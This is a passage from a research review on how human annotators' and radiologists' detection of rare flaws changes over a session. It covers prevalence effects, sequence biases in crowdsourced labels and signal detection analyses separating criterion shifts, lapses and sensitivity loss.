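The Norwegian and English results may be consistent. Norway's 5% fall over roughly 100 cases is close to the English central estimate of 4% and well inside its confidence interval. Both studies most likely show that when experts set their own pace, their detections fall by a few per cent per 100 cases and their false alarms fall by a considerably larger percentage.

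### Experiments with radiologists

Controlled experiments have produced both larger losses and gains. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six earlier experiments, merging two because their methods were very similar. The table shows the estimated change over one session in percentage points, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

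| Cases in the session | Share abnormal | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | 41% | +15* | −8* |
| 50 mammograms | 76% | −7 | −7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | 50% | −1 | −27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | 50% | −8* | −5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | 50% | −41* | −3 |

The CT experiment, in which images scrolled past at a fixed speed, had by far the worst result. In the last 25 cases, participants gave the lowest possible score to 41% of the scans with a nodule, up from 10% in the first 25. This fits the argument about pacing well, but those sessions were also among the longest, and each scan had 20 sections to search, so the fixed speed may not be the only cause.

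The chest X-ray results fit poorly with the view that self-pacing protects people, since the hit rate fell by eight points with no recorded constraint on pace. The gain over 27 mammograms, however, suggests that people need time to warm up. None of the experiments was designed to measure the effect of time on task, and most used only a few case orders, so the difficulty of particular cases could have distorted the trends. Participants also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients.

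People can also feel much more tired without doing measurably worse. In *Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023), 45 experienced readers examined 40 three-dimensional mammograms at their own speed, which took about 106 minutes. Of the paces in these studies, theirs, at 2.6 minutes a case, is the closest to that of comparing written answers. Twenty-one readers had a break, usually of less than ten minutes, and 24 worked straight through. Those without a break reported more fatigue, and their blinks became longer and slower as the session went on. Both groups were correct about 87% of the time.

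The comparison may have been too small to detect a real loss. In the group without a break, the median hit rate was 100% in the first half and 90% in the second, while the other group stayed at 92%. The drop was not statistically significant. With only 19 cancers in the set, it amounts to about one extra miss per reader. The groups also came mostly from different hospitals.

*Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study for readers of breast MRI scans, suggests a possible limit. Readers tended to have fewer false alarms but also fewer hits in larger batches, and their overall accuracy tended to worsen once they went past 50 scans in one batch.

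### How far annotators resemble screening experts

Annotation seems more like reading mammograms than watching a clock, because items stay in view and the annotator usually sets the pace, though a tight timer adds some of the pressure of a paced task. The English experts read mammograms from a median of 1.7 women a minute, which was faster than the annotators who compared stories worked but slower than the WarBias annotators late in their sessions. Reading mammograms is also monotonous. The protocol for the English trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as highly skilled and pressurised but "frequently intellectually nonchallenging".

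One important difference is expertise. The English experts each had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point to evidence that such experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal, which would help explain why they could speed up without missing many more cancers. Text probably doesn't allow this, because an annotator has to read the fourth paragraph to notice a wrong date in it. Annotators may also speed up more. The English experts' time per case fell by a quarter over 200 cases, while the WarBias annotators' median time per card fell by about 60%.

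Less experienced readers seem to suffer more from long hours. Partridge and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with five years' experience or less raised more false alarms with every hour of reading three-dimensional mammograms, while more experienced radiologists did not. In another study, trainees got worse at finding lung nodules after a day's work and consultants got slightly better. Annotators who are new to a set of guidelines are presumably more like the trainees.

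Low stakes could matter in a less direct way than the laboratory critics suggest. Self-pacing protects against lapses only if people notice them and look again. A radiologist who realises their mind has wandered has a strong reason to go back, because the image may show a cancer. An annotator who has read a paragraph without taking it in may just submit the judgment, especially if setting their own pace lets them earn more by finishing sooner.

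Like the English experts, the WarBias annotators sped up and flagged less, but their drop was larger. Their rejection rate fell by 78% from the start of a session to beyond the fiftieth card, while the experts' recalls fell by 30% over 200 women. If the self-pacing view is right, most of the lost rejections would have been false alarms, and the annotators would have caught planted errors about as often late in a session as early. Some of the fall may reflect cleaner cards and different annotators. But if much of it came from a stricter criterion for rejecting cards, the shift was probably large enough to reduce hits as well, even if the annotators could still tell good cards from bad ones.

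## The view that rarity and order matter more than hours

An annotator who checks a good model's output may read dozens of sound answers between flawed ones, and flaws become rarer as models improve. On the third view, this rarity explains more of the missed flaws than time on task does, and the previous item also affects whether the annotator misses a flaw. If so, an annotator would miss about the same share of flaws in the first ten minutes as in the third hour, unless the flaws became rarer or came in a different order.

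### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. When half of the pictures contained a tool, volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The volunteers missed these tools even though each picture stayed on the screen until they decided. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that in some experiments, untrained people have missed at least 40% of targets when 10% of displays or fewer contained one.

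People usually work for longer in the low-prevalence part of an experiment, because seeing 20 targets takes 2,000 pictures at 1% prevalence but only 40 at 50%. Fatigue could therefore explain why they miss more of the rare targets. Mixing common and rare targets in the same session avoids this problem, because any tiredness affects both. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022), participants searched for two features that appeared at different rates. They missed the rarer one more often and were slower to respond when they found it.

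*How did I miss that?* (2017) used a similar design, in which some targets were specific objects and others could be any member of a category. When the two were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category members. When category members made up a fifth of the targets, the rates were 5% and 37.5%. The difference disappeared when category members were four times as common as specific objects. Annotation guidelines also tend to mix narrow faults, such as a missing source, with broad ones, such as a misleading claim. If the broad faults are also rare, annotators will probably miss them most.

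The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists on the same cancers in two settings. They missed 30% when the cancers appeared in ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancer was common. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a member of the research team estimates that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening.

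This is the best evidence for the third view, because it allows a rough comparison within one profession. Rarity lowered the radiologists' hit rate by 18 percentage points. In the Norwegian screening data, the hit rate fell by less than two points between the 10th and the 100th case in a session. However, few annotators would see such a large change in prevalence from one project to the next. Reading a test set also differs from clinical work in other ways, including the consequences of a mistake for the patient.

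Rarity matters for each type of target as well as for targets overall. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, draws on millions of searches by players of a phone game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found these 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some players may never have learned what the rarest items looked like, which would exaggerate the effect of rarity itself. But annotators have the same difficulty with unusual flaws, since even a project in which 10% of answers are flawed can contain a type of flaw that an annotator meets once a month.

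### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that people can miss a target because they never look at it, or because they look at it and don't recognise it. Similarly, an annotator might skip the last paragraph of an answer, or read a doubtful claim there and let it pass.

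Rarity seems to encourage both kinds of miss. After many displays without a target, people give up the search sooner, since stopping early has seldom made them miss one. They also adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target, which is why low prevalence typically reduces false alarms as well as hits, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, separated these two changes from a loss of sensitivity. They varied prevalence gradually over 1,000 searches, so that targets went from very common to very rare and back. Observers' criterion changed with prevalence, as did the time they took to decide that a display held no target. Their d′ and the time they took to find a target did not change. Fatigue can't easily explain this pattern,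 because people don't become less tired halfway through a session, when targets were becoming common again.

How much each change contributes is less clear. If people missed rare targets only because they stopped too soon, making them slow down should help. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and this also raised false alarms. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early stopping as the explanation for missed rare targets in searches where the display keeps changing.

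Some misses are also slips. A person who has pressed the "no target" key hundreds of times in a row may press it again even as they notice the target. People who can correct their last answer catch some of these mistakes. Later research suggests that slips are a minor part of the effect. They should matter even less in annotation, particularly if each judgment needs a written justification.

### When rarity makes people flag more

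However, low prevalence sometimes makes people more willing to flag things. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out the blue dots from a set ranging from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Levari and colleagues named this "prevalence-induced concept change".

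Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction of the shift depended on feedback. They analysed data from 51 people who each judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. In each set, blue dots made up half of the first 200 and a tenth of the remaining 400. Once blue dots became rare, people became stricter about what counted as blue if they received feedback and more lenient if they didn't. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same with or without feedback.

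Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor different things in the two conditions. Without feedback, they can notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and they compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious. This caution can also outlast the feedback. In a second experiment with shapes instead of colours, people who started with feedback did not become more lenient when they later worked without it.

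Because annotators seldom learn whether a particular judgment was right, the dot experiments suggest that they might flag more doubtful items as flaws become rare, the opposite of what the third view predicts. But the radiologists in ordinary screening rarely got immediate feedback either, and they missed more cancers. Some laboratory searches have also produced the usual prevalence effect without feedback.

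The task may explain the difference. A single dot in the middle of a screen requires no searching, only classifying. Deciding whether a reply is condescending is more like deciding whether that dot is blue, but an annotator has to search a long answer to find a wrong date, much as one would search a cluttered picture for a tool. If so, rarity would make annotators miss more hidden errors, but might make them stretch a vague category to include milder cases. No experiment here tests this with text.

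### How one item affects the next

Researchers usually distinguish three sequence effects, which two consecutive items are enough to illustrate.

In a contrast effect, the previous item changes the standard of comparison. For example, a single clumsy phrase seems trivial to an annotator who has just read a badly garbled translation, so they pass a translation they would otherwise have flagged.

Assimilation works in the other direction. An annotator gives a poor translation 20 points out of 100, then uses that score as the starting point for a middling translation, which gets 45 instead of the 50 it would have received on its own.

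The gambler's fallacy is the belief that random streaks are less likely than they really are. An annotator who has just flagged an invented quotation thinks it unlikely that two answers in a row will be flawed, so they expect the next answer to be fine and give a suspicious quotation in it the benefit of the doubt.

Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both make consecutive decisions differ more than they should, so the two are hard to tell apart from the decisions alone. In the gambler's fallacy, the person forms an expectation before the next item appears, while contrast arises only once the person has seen it.

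When flaws are rare, a flawed item nearly always follows a sound one. Contrast with the sound item would make the flaw easier to notice, while assimilation toward it would make the flaw harder to notice.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied professionals who make many yes-or-no decisions and measured how much a "yes" on one case changed the chance of a "yes" on the next. They used about 150,000 decisions by 357 American asylum judges, an experiment in which Indian loan officers assessed old loan applications, and 1.5 million calls by baseball umpires on whether a pitch was a strike.

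| Decision | Change after a "yes" (percentage points) | Larger effect in a narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| Granting asylum | −0.5 | −3.3 for two similar cases on the same day, leaving out judges who nearly always grant or deny |
| Approving a loan, with pay that did not reward accuracy | −8 | −23 among officers with moderate approval rates |
| Calling a strike | −0.9 | −3.5 for pitches near the edge of the strike zone |

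Streaks had a larger effect. Judges, who granted asylum in 29% of cases on average, were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant it after two grants than after two denials. Umpires were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call a strike after two strikes in a row than after two balls.

The researchers had good reason to treat these differences as errors. Courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and judges take them in the order of filing. Cameras record where each pitch crosses the plate, so the analysis could compare calls on pitches in the same place. Chen and colleagues found that a previous strike made a difference of only 0.2 points for pitches that were obviously in or out, so the previous decision mattered mostly when the current one was hard.

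One weakness of the loan experiment is that most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who noticed this would have been right to expect a bad loan after several good ones. Chen and colleagues reply that officers weren't told this, and that those paid for accuracy had the most reason to exploit it. Yet the effect was close to zero among officers with stronger incentives, although it was still about 5 points among those of them with moderate approval rates. Officers who spent longer on a file were also less affected by their previous decision.

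Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. Once they accounted for the previous decision, a particularly strong previous case did not make the next one less likely to succeed, which it would have done if contrast were the cause. They accept that they can't rule contrast out, because they measured the quality of cases imperfectly.

These results probably apply better to comparisons than to rare flaws. In a comparison, each response has roughly even odds of being chosen, and a rater who has chosen response 1 four times in a row may start to feel that response 2 is due. When an annotator flags 5% of items, only one item in twenty follows a flag, and the chance of another flag can't fall by more than five percentage points. The judges who nearly always granted or nearly always denied asylum showed almost no such effect. Rarity and the gambler's fallacy are therefore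 unlikely to cause large losses in the same project.

### Sequence effects in crowdsourced labels

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for sequence effects in annotation itself. They used existing datasets from crowdsourcing, in which many paid workers label small batches of items online. Their regression predicts each label from the worker's previous label and from the correct answer:

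label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert label + noise

If workers judge each item on its merits, β₁ should be zero. A negative β₁ means workers tend to switch labels more than the items justify, as contrast or the gambler's fallacy would predict. A positive β₁ means they tend to repeat their previous label, as in assimilation. For yes-or-no labels, the researchers used the logistic version of this equation and also controlled for how often each worker answered "true" overall.

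In one dataset, workers judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first (textual entailment), in batches of 20. In another, workers judged which of two events happened first, in batches of ten sentence pairs. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.17 in the entailment task and −0.57 in the event task. If an item had an even chance of being labeled "true" after a "false", its chance after a "true" would be about 46% in the entailment task and 36% in the event task.

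The results were weaker when the researchers included all workers. The entailment coefficient shrank to −0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. For event ordering, the paper's text describes a small negative coefficient but its table shows a positive one, so the result for all workers is unclear. Mathur and colleagues point out that some workers gave every item the same label, which would hide any tendency to switch labels.

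Translation ratings showed the opposite pattern, with a translation tending to score higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well each of 100 translations conveyed the meaning of a reference text. There was no expert score, so the researchers used the average of at least 15 good workers instead. They converted each worker's ratings to standard deviations from that worker's mean. The coefficient was 0.030 for good workers and 0.192 for workers whose ratings had failed quality checks.

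The researchers then divided the translations into three groups by the score of the preceding translation. Those that followed a high-scoring translation received ratings 0.18 standard deviations higher, on average, than those that followed a low-scoring one. Mathur and colleagues think this difference is large enough to change the ranking of translation systems in an evaluation.

The gap of 0.18 is larger than the roughly 0.07 that a coefficient of 0.03 would produce if ratings follow a bell curve. The regression probably understates the effect, because it treats the average rating as correct and that average contains the same bias. The gap may overstate the effect, because it comes from comparing different translations without adjusting for their quality. With only about 1,200 translations in a fixed order, good ones may have followed good ones slightly more often by chance.

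In a fourth dataset, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive they were. None of the emotions showed a significant sequence effect on its own. Workers made six other ratings between one judgment of anger and the next, which may have weakened the influence of the earlier one. The dataset was also small, with 1,000 ratings per emotion.

### Why more annotators don't remove the bias

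Researchers often collect several judgments per item and average them so that errors cancel out. This works only if the errors differ between annotators. Suppose a good translation adds 0.1 to the rating of whatever comes next. If 15 workers all see the same good translation just before a second one, all 15 ratings of the second contain the extra 0.1, and so does their average.

In the translation data, every worker who received a batch saw its items in the same order. The gap shrank from 0.18 with one worker to 0.14 with five, but was still 0.12 with 15. Shuffling the items separately for each worker would have turned the bias into noise that averages out.

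Even a fixed order does little harm to a translation system's average score if the system's translations appear at random places in enough batches. The scores of individual translations remain biased, which matters for reward models because they learn from judgments of individual answers.

### Time on task and the previous item

If tired workers rely more on their previous rating, the sequence effect should grow over a batch. Mathur and colleagues split the 100 translations into thirds and estimated β₁ for each third.

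| Part of the batch | Good workers | Moderate workers | Workers who failed quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

Among good workers, the effect fell by about two-thirds. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers were still learning how to use the scale at the start and relied on the last rating as a guide. Workers who failed quality checks showed no such improvement, perhaps because they weren't trying hard enough to learn. The decline among good workers is evidence against simple fatigue, although learning could have outweighed a smaller effect of tiredness. The session was also short, since rating 100 single sentences takes much less time than a day of comparing long answers.

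Rarity and order can't explain every change during a session. Cancer was about as rare at the end of the English experts' sessions as at the start, and the experts already knew how rare it was, but they recalled fewer women as they went on and more again after a break. Annotators also apply the hate speech label less often later in a batch, even when the order is random.

A defender of the third view could reply that people respond to what they have seen recently as well as to what they know. A long run of healthy women might make an expert stricter, and a break might weaken that effect. The asylum data offer some support, since a judge's previous decision had about twice as much influence on a case heard the same day as on one heard the next day. If so, a long session would raise the criterion because of its long run of sound items, and adding flawed items late in the session should lower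 it again without any rest. Wolfe and Van Wert's observers did respond to such a change, but across 1,000 quick searches rather than several hours of reading.

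## Do people stop seeing flaws or stop reporting them?

An annotator who flags fewer flaws late in a session may have become worse at recognising them, or may still notice them but no longer think them worth reporting. The annotator probably needs rest if recognition has declined, but may only need a reminder of the standard if they have become more lenient.

Psychologists who think detection falls with time have often blamed a loss of sensitivity, arguing that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Explanations that stress self-pacing and the rarity of flaws fit better with a stricter criterion for reporting them. A stricter criterion also seems to explain most of the change in radiologists' decisions during a session.

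Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling hit rate can't show whether people have stopped seeing flaws or stopped reporting them, because both changes lower it. Researchers also need the false alarm rate, which should fall too if people have only become stricter about what they report as a flaw.

Psychologists started making this comparison in the early 1960s, and their results conflicted from the start. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that d′ held steady during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used a different task, found that it fell. In 1977, John Swets reviewed about 30 newer studies. The criterion consistently became stricter over time, but d′ fell in only some studies, by about 20%. In a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, however, sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the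 138 experimental conditions.

### When false alarms are close to zero

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these losses of sensitivity weren't real. Modern vigilance tasks are often so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms. If people then become stricter about what they report, their hits fall but false alarms have almost no room to fall, so d′ drops even if sensitivity hasn't changed.

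Suppose an observer with a true d′ of 3.6 sees 100 non-targets in each half of a session. In the first half, the observer reports 90% of the targets and makes one false alarm on average. The criterion then becomes stricter, which cuts the hit rate to 80% and the expected number of false alarms to 0.3. The observer could easily make no false alarms in either half. A standard correction would then replace both zero false-alarm rates with about 0.5%, so the measured d′ would fall from 3.86 to 3.42 even though the true d′ hasn't changed.

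Thomson and colleagues tested their argument with an online task in which people watched a stream of words for 12 minutes and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects. For the second group, some were lures (creatures without four legs), which appeared as often as the targets and produced more false alarms. When the researchers counted all the non-targets, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become stricter about responding. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, the second group still became stricter, but its sensitivity did not fall.

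Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) correctly replied, in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, that a shortage of false alarms also distorts measures of the criterion. In the example above, the true criterion rises by 0.44 but the measured one by only 0.22. Too few false alarms can therefore cast doubt on an apparent loss of sensitivity without proving that a change in criterion explains the whole decrement.

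Fraulini and colleagues also object that lures create three categories of item, but the usual analysis assumes two. This objection seems weaker because, as they acknowledge, signal detection theory allows a separate d′ for each pair of categories. They also doubt that an uncontrolled online task could measure vigilance properly.

Scarce false alarms can't explain every reported loss of sensitivity. Mackworth and Taylor's observers made plenty of false alarms, and their d′ fell even when the task required them to choose between alternatives, which removes the influence of the criterion. In the radar experiment by Haubert and colleagues, the average d′ and criterion imply that the false alarm rate rose from roughly 1.5% in the first ten minutes to 2% in the last ten, whereas a stricter criterion alone should have lowered it.

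Large falls in d′ still appear in new research. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ fell by an average of slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes among people who received no feedback during an 18-minute task. Switching to A′, a popular alternative to d′, doesn't solve the problem of separating sensitivity from the response criterion. In simulations described in *The vigilance decrement*, A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, whatever the true sensitivity.

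### How psychometric curves separate the causes

Lapses of attention make it harder to tell whether people have stopped seeing flaws or stopped reporting them. A person whose attention is elsewhere for part of a session reports fewer flaws and may also make fewer false alarms, which can look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. The hit and false alarm rates are only two numbers, too few to estimate sensitivity, the criterion, how often people lapse and how they guess when they do.

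Researchers can get more information by varying how visible the signal is. For example, they show pairs of dots and ask people to report any gap wider than a certain standard. Some gaps are obviously too narrow, some are close to the standard, and some are unmistakably wide. The researchers plot how often people say "yes" at each width, which usually gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. They then fit the same formula to the first few minutes of the session and to the last few, and compare the results:

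P(x) = g + (1 − g − l)F(x)

Here P(x) is the chance of a "yes" at visibility x, and F(x) is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate, g, is how often people say "yes" when there is nothing to report, and it sets the bottom of the psychometric curve. The lapse rate, l, sets the top. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans*, a hearing study that uses this formula, calculates l from how far listeners fall short of 100% on the strongest signals. The position of F reflects the criterion, because a stricter person needs a more visible signal before saying "yes". Its slope reflects sensitivity, because a person who can tell similar signals apart goes from "no" to "yes" over a narrow range of visibility.

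A stricter criterion moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. Lower sensitivity makes the curve flatter, more lapses lower its top, and fewer "yes" guesses lower its bottom.

The next table uses the formula to calculate the share of each kind of item that an invented annotator flags. In the first row, the annotator has no guesses or lapses. In the later rows, the criterion is half a standard deviation higher, F's spread is 50% wider, or the lapse rate is 15%.

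| | Sound items | Subtle flaws | Moderate flaws | Obvious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 7% | 31% | 84% | over 99% |
| Stricter criterion | 2% | 16% | 69% | 99% |
| Lower sensitivity | 16% | 37% | 75% | 98% |
| More lapses | 6% | 26% | 72% | 85% |

If the three kinds of flaw are equally common, a stricter criterion and more lapses both reduce the overall hit rate from 72% to about 61%, so someone who saw only that number couldn't tell which had happened. Calculating d′ from the overall rates would wrongly suggest that lapses reduce sensitivity, because they would lower d′ from 2.07 to 1.86 even though the annotator is as sensitive as before whenever they pay attention.

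### What the curve studies found

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied this method to 99 young adults. According to their conference paper *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* (2020), participants judged gaps between dots for 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the first four minutes with the last four. Each person saw too few signals in four minutes for a reliable curve, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate everyone's curves together. By the end, participants had a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses.

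The loss of sensitivity proved hard to reproduce. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online with 129 people. They found "decisive" evidence of more lapses, "strong" evidence of a stricter criterion and only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity. By convention, evidence is decisive when the data are more than 100 times as likely under one hypothesis as under another, and anecdotal when the ratio is below three. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, ran another, preregistered replication and attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

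Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, fitted curves to existing data from 553 people who had done a different task. Participants usually reported which way an arrow pointed, but had to press another key if it appeared slightly above or below its usual position. An earlier analysis had found a highly significant fall in A′, but the fitted curves indicated a change in criterion and more lapses, with no robust change in sensitivity. The commentary suggests that McCarley and Yamani's participants may have gradually lost track of the standard gap, which they had to remember, while still seeing the dots as well as before.

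McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tried to provoke a loss of sensitivity. They showed 356 people a pair of dots in flickering visual noise 40 times a minute, a pace that should strain attention. They found decisive evidence that the criterion became stricter, lapses increased and "yes" guesses became rarer. They also found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They reanalysed an earlier study that had reported such a loss, and traced it to a badly specified model. If a model leaves out one cause of missed signals, that cause can distort the fitted slope.

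Judging numbers is more like annotation than judging dots is. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley had 180 people play cybersecurity officers for 12 minutes. Every 1.5 seconds, they saw four three-digit numbers and had to decide whether these represented normal activity (averaging 490) or an attack (averaging 510). Attacks made up 20% of the trials.

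Hits and false alarms both changed by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes. People were inattentive on 5% of trials at the start and 7% at the end, and their chance of guessing "attack" when inattentive fell from 70% to 56%. Together, these changes imply that people missed about 1.5% of even unmistakable attacks at the start and 3% at the end. But they also became slightly better at estimating the average, which roughly cancelled the loss.

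| Study | People | Criterion | Lapses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani, dots | 99 | Stricter | More | Lower |
| Gyles and colleagues, dots online | 129 | Stricter | More | Unclear |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues, arrows | 553 | Stricter | More | No robust change |
| McCarley and colleagues, dots in noise | 356 | Stricter | More | No loss |
| Gyles and colleagues, numbers | 180 | Unchanged | More | Slightly higher |

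Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar conclusion without fitting curves. Their participants had to call every image "short" or "long", so the researchers could distinguish a wrong answer from a failure to answer. The criterion rose over successive blocks of about five minutes, while d′ did not change significantly. Participants also failed to answer more often, but this did not cause the shift in criterion. The result is particularly relevant to annotators, who usually have to answer every item too.

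On this evidence, people in vigilance tasks mostly become less willing to report signals and more often stop paying attention. The 2026 dot study deserves more weight than the 2021 one because it had over three times as many participants and used conditions meant to bring out a loss of sensitivity. But much of this work comes from one research group, and none of it tested people reading text at their own pace. *The vigilance decrement* warns against ruling out losses of sensitivity in every task, and recommends repeating the older comparisons between tasks with methods that avoid these distortions.

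### Why the criterion might drift

One explanation is that people begin by expecting too many signals. In the 1970s Craig proposed that observers gradually match how often they say "yes" to how often signals seem to occur. Craig found strong support across 30 published studies for the idea that people report too many signals at first and then cut back. Fraulini and colleagues note that Craig regarded this as a result of poor training.

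This could explain part of the fall in rejections during sessions of the WarBias project. If so, telling annotators roughly how many flaws to expect might prevent some of the drift.

A definite standard may also help keep the criterion stable. Gyles and colleagues suggest that the criterion didn't shift in their number task because the instructions told participants that normal activity usually fell below 500 and attacks usually exceeded it. Participants could remember that number instead of working out a standard as they went. Annotators told to flag every wrong date have a similarly definite standard, unlike those told to flag "misleading" claims.

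### Subtle and obvious flaws

A stricter criterion mainly makes annotators report fewer subtle flaws. In the table for the invented annotator, it halves the share of subtle flaws flagged but barely changes the share of obvious ones. Lapses make annotators miss the same proportion of every kind of flaw, including glaring ones. A manager who plants only glaring errors would notice lapses but could overlook an annotator who has stopped reporting half the subtle flaws they used to flag.

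When raters must pick the better of two answers, lapses in attention add noise to the data but don't favour flawed answers the way passing every doubtful item does. An inattentive rater will still choose the better answer about half the time by chance, so a rater who is inattentive on 10% of pairs will get about 5% of the obvious comparisons wrong.

### Telling the causes apart in labelling data

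The most direct test is to plant flaws of varying difficulty at random points in the session. Researchers could measure each flaw's difficulty beforehand by how often fresh annotators catch it. If detection of the obvious flaws falls late in the session, lapses are the likely cause. If detection falls only for the subtle flaws, the annotators' criterion or sensitivity has probably changed.

Correct items that look flawed can help show whether annotators have stopped seeing flaws or stopped reporting them. A surprising but correct date, for example, would work like Thomson and colleagues' lures, by producing enough false alarms to measure. If annotators have become stricter about what they flag, they will flag fewer of these items and fewer subtle flaws. If they have lost sensitivity, they will more often confuse these items with subtly flawed ones.

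Researchers can also ask annotators to rate how suspicious each item seems, then calculate hits and false alarms for every possible cut-off on the scale. Annotators who have only become stricter about what they flag will pass more flawed items but still rate them as more suspicious than sound ones. In 1970 Swets and Kristofferson recommended measuring performance at several levels of strictness, using signals weak enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2, and aiming for false alarm rates above 2%.

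All of this requires many planted items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate for obvious flaws from 5% to 10%, a project would need about 430 judgments of such flaws from early in sessions and another 430 from late in sessions. The WarBias project collected 109 reviews of planted errors in total. Most projects would have to pool data from many annotators, as the curve studies did.

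## Exhaustion, wandering thoughts or unrewarded effort

Psychologists still disagree about why people who watch for rare signals become stricter about what they count as a signal and lapse more often over time. The disagreement matters for annotation because the remedy depends on the cause. Annotators who have exhausted some mental resource need rest, but those who have stopped reading carefully because they get no reward for it need a better reason to do it.

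### Five explanations

The most popular explanation is depletion, the idea that the hard work of watching drains a limited mental resource. Its supporters expect harder tasks to cause steeper declines and rest to restore detection. They have often been vague about what the resource is, though some link it to the brain's energy supply.

Other psychologists think vigilance tasks demand too little. Early versions of this idea blamed low arousal, but that didn't explain why people find these tasks tiring and stressful. In 1997 Robertson and colleagues proposed that repetition makes responses routine, so people withdraw effort and carry on mindlessly. If so, the work should feel undemanding, and people should miss more signals when the responses become more routine.

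Mind-wandering theorists agree that attention leaves the task, but think it moves to unrelated thoughts, such as plans for the evening. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, explain that people should report more off-task thoughts over time if attention drifts away from an unstimulating task, but fewer if a mental resource is running out, presumably because those thoughts need the resource too.

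Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined these ideas in 2015 in their resource-control account. They argue that the resource stays constant but people's minds drift towards their own thoughts by default. Staying on task takes executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist distraction, and this control weakens with time. People whose control doesn't weaken should therefore keep detecting signals. Thomson and colleagues suggest that control weakens because people settle for less effortful strategies when signals are unlikely. Hemmerich and colleagues find this explanation rather abstract.

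Kurzban, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, explain the decline without assuming any loss of capacity. People can do only a few things at once, so they keep weighing the current task's value against that of alternatives such as daydreaming. As time passes, the task usually becomes less valuable and the alternatives more tempting. Boredom is a sign that this has happened. On this account, making good performance more rewarding should slow the decline even without rest.

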